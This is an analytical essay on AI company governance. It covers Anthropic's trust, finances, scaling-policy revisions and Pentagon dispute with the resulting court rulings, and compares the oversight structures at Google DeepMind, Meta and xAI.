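Nasdaq exempts a company from some of its usual rules if a single holder or group has most of the voting power over directors. Anthropic claims this "controlled company" status and has used it to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors and oversees governance. In most listed companies, only independent directors sit on that committee. She also chairs the board and, as president, reports to her brother, so an executive now helps choose the directors who supervise executives.

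KSL reports that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, while The Legal 500 attributes that status to the founders' share. Anthropic arranged to issue this share immediately before the listing so that the controlled-company exemption would apply from the start. Either way, independent shareholders lose a protection they would normally have.

The Trust appointed both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is an AI researcher. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience holding back a product until the evidence is good enough and bearing the cost of the delay. He also runs Novartis full-time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the right to halt a release, but nothing Anthropic has announced gives its committee the same right.

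### The money Anthropic has raised and promised

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* reports that the listing raised a further $81.3 billion from the main offering and $12.2 billion from extra shares sold by the banks. A private sale raised about $26 billion more, for a total of around $120 billion. Some of that money may have gone to selling shareholders, but Mint puts Anthropic's reserves at about $250 billion. The shares fell below their offer price within days, which does not affect the money Anthropic has already received.

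Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times the figure a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives an operating loss of $693 million for the half, and Kahawatungu reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter, so the first-quarter operating loss must have been about $1.7 billion. Of the $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion is the same kind of accounting charge that inflated OpenAI's loss in 2025.

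Anthropic's computing bills are harder to pin down, because published totals run from about $450 billion to more than $800 billion. They appear to measure different things:

- The Wall Street Journal's figure, which thezvi quotes, is about $450 billion of cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. It includes $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, payable "regardless of actual usage", and up to $86 billion for two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda.
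- Kahawatungu adds up the contracts with seven named suppliers and reaches $637 billion. Its list includes Broadcom, which designs chips and does not rent out cloud capacity, and that probably explains much of the $187 billion difference.
- The highest totals, from thezvi and from Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of the prospectus, come to $800 billion or more and seem to cover all spending promised on data centres and computing.

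The $450 billion figure is the most useful for a board that wants to know how much spending it could refuse, because it mostly covers bills Anthropic must pay whatever happens. Some of the larger totals may never come due. SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, also supplies Anthropic with computing, and PitchBook (2026) notes that either side can end that arrangement on 90 days' notice. The contract therefore commits Anthropic to little, but the capacity is unreliable because a competitor could withdraw it on the same notice.

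Spread evenly over seven to ten years, the $450 billion in firm contracts comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate, which would cover those contracts but not much else. At $800 billion over ten years, the bill would be $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current annualized revenue. OpenAI's position is considerably worse, because its yearly commitments are several times its revenue.

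Anthropic could also afford to lose a few customers. Its five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%. Bloomberg reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, or about $1.8 billion. If those five kept the same share that quarter, they brought in an average of about $840 million each. Anthropic could have lost two of them without making an adjusted loss, even if its costs had stayed the same, and its cash would have lasted for years after that. This suggests that its directors have more financial room to refuse demands than OpenAI's do.

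Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also strategic investors. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). The Legal 500 also counts $30 billion from Google and $42 billion from Broadcom in convertible notes among the money raised, which would mean that two suppliers provided about half of the $141.1 billion. Their non-voting shares keep them out of board elections but do not reduce Anthropic's need for chips, and Google and Amazon alone account for almost half of the $450 billion. However, Anthropic has more than one large supplier, which by Emerson's rule weakens each one's power over the company.

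### Customers refused and investors accepted

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its mission may lead it to make decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times, and to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. These warnings do not commit Anthropic to giving anything up. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders cannot later sue over not having been told of them. Anthropic also warns of the opposite risk, that competition, rapid growth or the loss of senior staff could pull it away from its mission.

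Anthropic's actual refusals are better evidence. It does not sell to companies under Chinese control, which means giving up revenue that competitors might accept. The rule fits the company's long-standing concern about authoritarian governments gaining powerful AI. It also fits American policy, so Anthropic lost little goodwill at home. A dispute over military uses did far more political damage and led the US government to label the company a supply-chain risk.

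Anthropic was less firm about its investors. It had been wary of money from the Gulf states but changed its mind in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* reported that the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign fund, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September. Singapore's sovereign fund also took part. It is reasonable to treat investors differently from customers, because a Chinese-controlled customer would get to use the models, whereas a minority investor gets a financial return and little say over the company. But Anthropic made this distinction when it needed capital, and an investor that can supply billions more in the next round has some influence even without a vote, though nobody has shown that Qatar used any.

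Anthropic now has $250 billion, so it could easily turn such investors away. Its decision will be a better test of its principles than its conduct in 2025, when it was competing for money with much larger companies.

### Pausing alone

Anthropic's most important promise of restraint was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which ties the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous its capabilities are. In the original version, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities got ahead of safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, recounts that employees told a critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

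Anthropic's commitment to pause was implicit from the start, and the first version of its policy also let the company revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Later versions weakened the commitment step by step, and itbb observes that Anthropic's valuation was higher at each step. That pattern fits mission drift, but it does not prove that money caused the change. Over the same years, competitors' models improved and the case that stopping alone would achieve little grew stronger.

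The 2026 revision, version 3.0, does not require Anthropic to pause on its own. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* describes it as a voluntary framework in which staff assess catastrophic risks and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval. The board and the Trust receive the approved risk reports. In its prospectus, Anthropic takes the same approach to a proposal to slow down the most advanced AI. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, thezvi reports, but considers the rest of the proposal worthwhile only if the whole industry joins.

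Anthropic's argument resembles the reasoning of directors in Weiss's model who believe that a worse company would take their place. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic can always make it, because there will always be a competitor that has not stopped. It also becomes more persuasive as the company has more to lose. Anthropic goes further in the prospectus, telling investors that it will fall behind unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Critics of the lab regard using AI this way as one of the most dangerous things a developer can do.

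OpenAI paused in 2026 without waiting for other developers, which complicates the claim that pausing alone is pointless. A lab can clearly manage a short pause to fix a known fault. A pause of many months while researchers look for a safeguard that does not exist yet would be harder, and no lab has tried one.

### Whether a limited power is worth having

Most critics of the Trust want it to be stronger. The 2024 critique argued that it might be powerless, because shareholders could override it and Anthropic had published little about how. When ailabwatch later obtained the certificate, it reported that its concerns "all still stand in some form", though finding nothing worse was mildly reassuring. Loops wants Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might bind the Trust's choice of directors. The public record contains no case in which the trustees overruled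 the founders, removed a director or stopped a release, so by Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard the Trust's power remains a claim.

The Trust's defenders reply that its power can be limited and still matter, just as an American president's veto matters even though Congress can override it. Morley and colleagues describe the Trust as a modest experiment, with an override so that its designers could correct mistakes. They and Anthropic's other advisers also favored a modest design to keep the company intact. "Stability is a key," Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic during the design, told TheWrap after OpenAI's crisis. She still thought a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic, while Israel told worried investors and customers that it could not.

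OpenAI's experience in 2023 partly supports the defenders, since a board with far more legal power lost most of its members after using it. Trustees who can only choose directors have fewer chances to start a conflict they will lose. Their appointees also owe duties to shareholders, so investors have less reason to try to remove them. Fried and Reiter (2026) worry that mission bodies with too much power can harm investors and defeat their own purpose. On that view, an override is a useful protection.

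The Trust's power may have lasted because it is well designed or because it has never got in anyone's way, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. The founders have welcomed the Trust's appointees so far, and they added their own controlling share while the Trust had an empty seat. The Trust did not publicly object. It may have approved, since founders who share its mission are arguably a better defence against outside shareholders than five part-time trustees. Or it may have lacked the votes, the information or the inclination to resist. The trustees have not said which.

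## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its competitors' contracts

In February 2026, eight months before Anthropic published its prospectus, Dario Amodei rejected a contract term that the US Department of Defense demanded. It was Anthropic's clearest refusal of a large customer. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors. The contract was tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue, but the response threatened billions of dollars of other business.

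### The agreements of 2025

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*. The companies were to build AI agents for various parts of the department's work. xAI also launched Grok for Government, a set of products that federal agencies could buy through the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency.

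Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and it later supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Much of the public information about the relationship comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had recorded no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2026.

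### The terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its rules for commercial customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development as another permitted use. The rules prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

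In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Accounts of its refusal tend to leave out that the pressure changed its terms.

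Amodei explained the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences, an objection that would weaken as models improved. Neither better models nor a promise to stay within the law would resolve his objection to surveillance, because he argued that AI made possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

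A military operation made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. RedState reports that Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a Pentagon software vendor. Lin could not tell from the record what the executive's concern was, and nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection.

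Michael also described a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a commander it would have sounded like having to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of an operation.

### The February order and the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company's products out of its systems for fear of sabotage or interference. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without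 the bans. Lin found the two threats hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

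The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began removing Claude.

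Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It sued in California over the social media orders and one of the designations. It challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because the law behind that designation allows challenges only there.

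| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
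| Next step | Appeal expected | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin suspended the orders in March. The government then removed the labels and let its employees and contractors use Claude again, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

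The courts' final rulings differ partly because they applied different laws. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the 2018 law covers this. That law applies to anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. RedState quotes Katsas as saying he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Lin applied a law about adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system, and found that it did not fit an American company's openly stated contract limits.

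The judges also disagreed about the facts. Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. She also accepted unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before installation. The two bans bound the Pentagon only by contract. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it enough that Anthropic shapes the model before delivery.

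Their sharpest disagreement concerns free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon signed an agreement with it in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when the talks failed. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the two bans had been in force for two years without causing alarm. Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute had reached the press, and Michael's memo justifying it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

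Both explanations can be partly right. The refused term explains the timing of the government's action well, but not why the Pentagon needed to do more than cancel a contract. Lin was considering sweeping posts by the president and Hegseth, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower formal order. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, nevertheless describes the two findings on speech as inconsistent.

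Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. In California, the government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic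 blacklist*, 2026).

### Why a small contract carried so much pressure

Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and half of that is about 0.3% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. If the Pentagon had only cancelled the agreement, Anthropic would have lost little revenue.

The government could also hurt Anthropic's business with other customers. The company told Lin that the measures together could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could earn from the Pentagon agreement in a year. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract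 switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have gone even further. Google does business with the military, so a ban on "any commercial activity" would have stopped it from selling computing to Anthropic, which relies on Google as a main supplier of both computing power and capital. Government lawyers soon told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing. But customers and investors had to make decisions before they heard this narrower version, and a cautious company's lawyers would tell it to avoid Anthropic in the meantime.

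Anthropic could withstand losing a few of its largest customers. The government was a much smaller customer, but it could make many other customers hesitate at the same time, a kind of leverage that a list of a lab's largest customers does not show.

In June 2026 the government also restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and it later lifted the restrictions. Export controls affect a lab's foreign sales whether or not it has ever sold to the military. That month Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the government's power to shut the company down as a problem for its planned listing. Such an order is harder for a lab's directors to plan for than a lost contract, because they cannot replace a foreign market by finding another buyer at home.

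The government also depended on Anthropic, which probably helped the company hold out. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it that month, and Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for US government work. Organisations in the earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, though Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed.

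By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By Emerson's rule, the more of these models the Pentagon can use, the less power Anthropic has over it. Anthropic's advantage with Mythos will last only until a competitor can match it.

The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, whose revenue kept growing and whose listing went ahead. This is only weak evidence that a lab can ignore this kind of pressure, because Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month. Anthropic still warns in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the cases end, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

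### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI and xAI gave way to the Pentagon's demands.

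OpenAI's published limits nevertheless closely resemble the two that led to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Its 8 July statement of principles rules out three uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company says these limits apply to its existing work for the Pentagon.

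One possible explanation is who decides whether a use is allowed. Canadian Lawyer reports that the Pentagon thought Anthropic's limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them. If so, the Pentagon could sign a contract that repeats those rules without giving up any control, as long as it interprets them itself. A supplier that can say a lawful operation breaks the contract has something closer to the veto that Hegseth objected to. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety measures that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just won the work Anthropic had lost, and his memo is not proof that the measures are ineffective.

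Another explanation is that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for speaking out and would have accepted its terms from a quieter supplier. Lin's ruling supports this, as does an email Michael sent a day after Hegseth signed the formal designations, saying a deal was close. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected this explanation. The wording of the contracts, especially any clause on who settles disputes over a use, would help show which explanation is better.

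Google had fewer public commitments to abandon because it had dropped a pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance from its principles in 2025. In March, staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, even as the Pentagon was looking for other suppliers. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage professional debate among the people who best understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. This backing from competitors' employees suggests that support for limits on military use was not confined to Anthropic.

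### Who made the decisions

At Anthropic, Amodei negotiated by email, attended the meeting with Hegseth alongside Sarah Heck, the head of policy, and issued the refusal. Lin's account of the undisputed facts mentions neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors may well have discussed the matter in private, since boards would normally be told about a threat to billions of dollars of revenue. But the Trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April, after the refusal.

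Anthropic's refusal is therefore good evidence that its chief executive was willing to accept harm to the company for a principle. It is much weaker evidence about the mission body, which would matter most if a chief executive wanted to agree. Michael claimed in his memo that Anthropic was using the negotiations for its own public relations. A reputation for caution probably helps Anthropic recruit staff and win some customers. But Lin found that the private talks were respectful throughout, and the measures Amodei risked were too severe to be justified by any likely publicity benefit.

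It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. If a contract covering autonomous weapons counts as a safety matter under OpenAI's charter, directors had to judge it on the mission alone, but if it counts as an ordinary commercial deal, they could also weigh revenue and the government's goodwill.

Google and xAI have no separate mission body that could have reviewed their agreements with the Pentagon.

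### Who should limit military use

The case against Anthropic's limits is partly about democracy and partly about reliability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Michael welcomed the September ruling by writing that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Katsas was more concerned that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to check them as it would hardware. This last argument is strong, but Lin pointed out that it applies equally to every other developer's models.

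The two sides disagree about what the government may do, beyond declining to buy, to a supplier that attaches conditions to its product. Nobody in the dispute argues that Anthropic must sell to the military, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the designation for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that sells a product the military comes to depend on and then "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

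Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress meant the 2018 law to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the defense secretary's demands or may be labeled a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the label now applies to a logistics company that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone, or to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer who does not pay.

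In an October brief, seventeen former national security officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). If the ruling stands, directors at every lab that sells to the government will have to weigh the risk of such a designation before refusing a Pentagon demand. A board with a strong legal duty to its mission could still refuse, but it would also put the lab's business with other customers at risk.

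Anthropic regards military work as consistent with its mission. In its prospectus, the company warns that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and commits to working with free societies to prevent this. On that view, a lab that refuses all defence work leaves democracies with worse tools or with suppliers who care less about safety. This also makes limits harder to keep, because each refusal now sets back the mission as well as losing revenue. A chief executive who believed the argument more strongly than Amodei does could drop both bans in good faith.

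OpenAI's version of the argument gives companies a smaller role. In its July principles, it says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses. Such a law could resolve Amodei's complaint that existing rules do not cover AI surveillance. It would also bind the Pentagon no matter which developer's model it used, which no single supplier's contract can do.

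## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: developers without a separate mission body

Google, Meta and xAI have no foundation or trust with a duty to question a military contract, a product or a model release. DeepMind and xAI each belong to a larger company, and Meta builds its models in-house. One or two founders control most of the votes at Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX (xAI's parent). These companies' other businesses pay for much of the AI, so the developers do not need to raise money from venture investors, but each depends on a funder it cannot easily replace.

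### DeepMind's search for independence

When Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, before OpenAI existed, DeepMind's founders asked for an outside check on how Google used their technology, and Google promised them an ethics board. Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it had reviewed or stopped any projects.

The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal form because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. They negotiated with Google for years, and the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a structure used by nonprofits. Google ended the talks in spring 2021, and DeepMind remained a subsidiary.

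Emerson's rule explains much of this. Before the sale, the founders could have kept the company or looked for another buyer, and they used that freedom to secure a promise of an ethics board. Afterwards, Alphabet supplied nearly all of DeepMind's revenue, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt. The founders could still threaten to resign, but Alphabet would have kept the lab.

A separate legal structure might have protected DeepMind less than its founders hoped. OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control in 2023 and still had to reinstate Altman. DeepMind relied on Google even more than OpenAI relied on Microsoft. But directors with a duty to the mission could have objected formally, and Google would have had to overrule or replace them.

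In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team, Google Brain. The combined lab builds the Gemini models that Google puts into its products, so its researchers now face commercial demands from their own management. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group whose expert panel graded nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), describes it as unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause in frontier development. The institute notes that such offers, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on competitors stopping too. Hassabis would presumably also need Google's consent to pause.

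### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google once gave up a military contract even though it had no separate mission body. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. It then published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

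Google removed that list in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security, among other goals. Hassabis had helped negotiate the promise of an ethics board eleven years earlier.

Google did not need the Pentagon's money. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, and the Pentagon agreement Google signed five months after removing the list was worth up to $200 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of that. Google may have wanted the government's goodwill or larger cloud contracts later, or Hassabis and Manyika may have believed their argument, which resembles the one Anthropic makes for defence work. The principles were company policy, so Google's managers could drop the promise without asking anyone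 outside the company.

The absence of a mission body can't fully explain why developers reversed their bans on military use. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have such bodies, did so between 2024 and 2026, as did Meta. Anthropic kept two limits, but the Trust is not known to have helped.

### Who can overrule Mark Zuckerberg

Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns roughly an eighth of the company's shares but controls about three-fifths of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The directors have the legal power to dismiss him, but he can replace them at the next election. Outside investors therefore cannot force him to release a model early or hold one back.

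Meta's board has an audit and risk committee and a privacy committee, the latter required by a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Neither has a publicly stated power to halt a model release like that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Meta also funds an independent Oversight Board through a trust and has agreed to carry out that board's rulings on individual posts on its social networks. The Oversight Board has no such power over AI models, but it shows that a founder-controlled company can choose to bind itself to outsiders' decisions on a particular subject.

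Without a mission body, much of the pressure to refuse a project has to come from employees, as it did at Google in 2018. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. That is a bigger problem at Meta than at a company where a worried researcher could also go to a trustee.

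### How xAI dropped its public purpose

xAI is the only one of the three developers that once had a public purpose in its charter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation (PBC).

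xAI's stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", which mentions neither AI nor safety. However, Nevada's reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that an outsider must assess the company's public impact every year and that the company must publish a report.

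xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it. That was also the month in which it raised $6 billion, according to a New York Times report that Fan and Nguyen cite. New investors might have wanted a simpler company, or Musk might have wanted to avoid the yearly report, but the timing alone doesn't establish either motive.

xAI went on calling itself a Nevada benefit corporation in court. The Future of Life Institute, drawing on documents gathered by the legal group LASST, dates this from November 2024, when xAI filed suit against OpenAI, to at least May 2025. Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its public mission at a time when his own company had already dropped the legal duty to have one.

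Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk, pressed by OpenAI's lawyer at the 2026 trial, said running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI has that risk. He added that he had never objected to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one. His position is consistent, since xAI was never a nonprofit, but no one at xAI has the job of guarding against the risk he acknowledged.

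### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk has since combined xAI with two of his other companies, the social network X and the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. xAI acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its stock market listing. SpaceX's accounts treat both mergers as deals between companies under common control, which means that Musk was on both sides. Fairness rules for such deals protect shareholders, but nobody had a duty to consider how the merger with SpaceX would affect the safety of xAI's models.

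Fortune (2026) puts Musk's share of SpaceX's votes after the listing at about 82.4%. Holders of his class of shares also elect a majority of the board. SpaceX uses the same Nasdaq exemption for controlled companies as Anthropic does, but it has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust.

SpaceX is also a much less financially secure parent company than Google or Meta. It lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, and only Starlink, its satellite internet business, was profitable, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The AI unit, which includes X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, although a contract to rent computing capacity to Anthropic should bring in $1.25 billion a month.

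xAI, SpaceX's AI unit, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. In that quarter it also accounted for $7.72 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending. SpaceX's cash fell by $8.9 billion in those three months, to $15.85 billion. At that rate, the cash would have run out in less than six months without new money.

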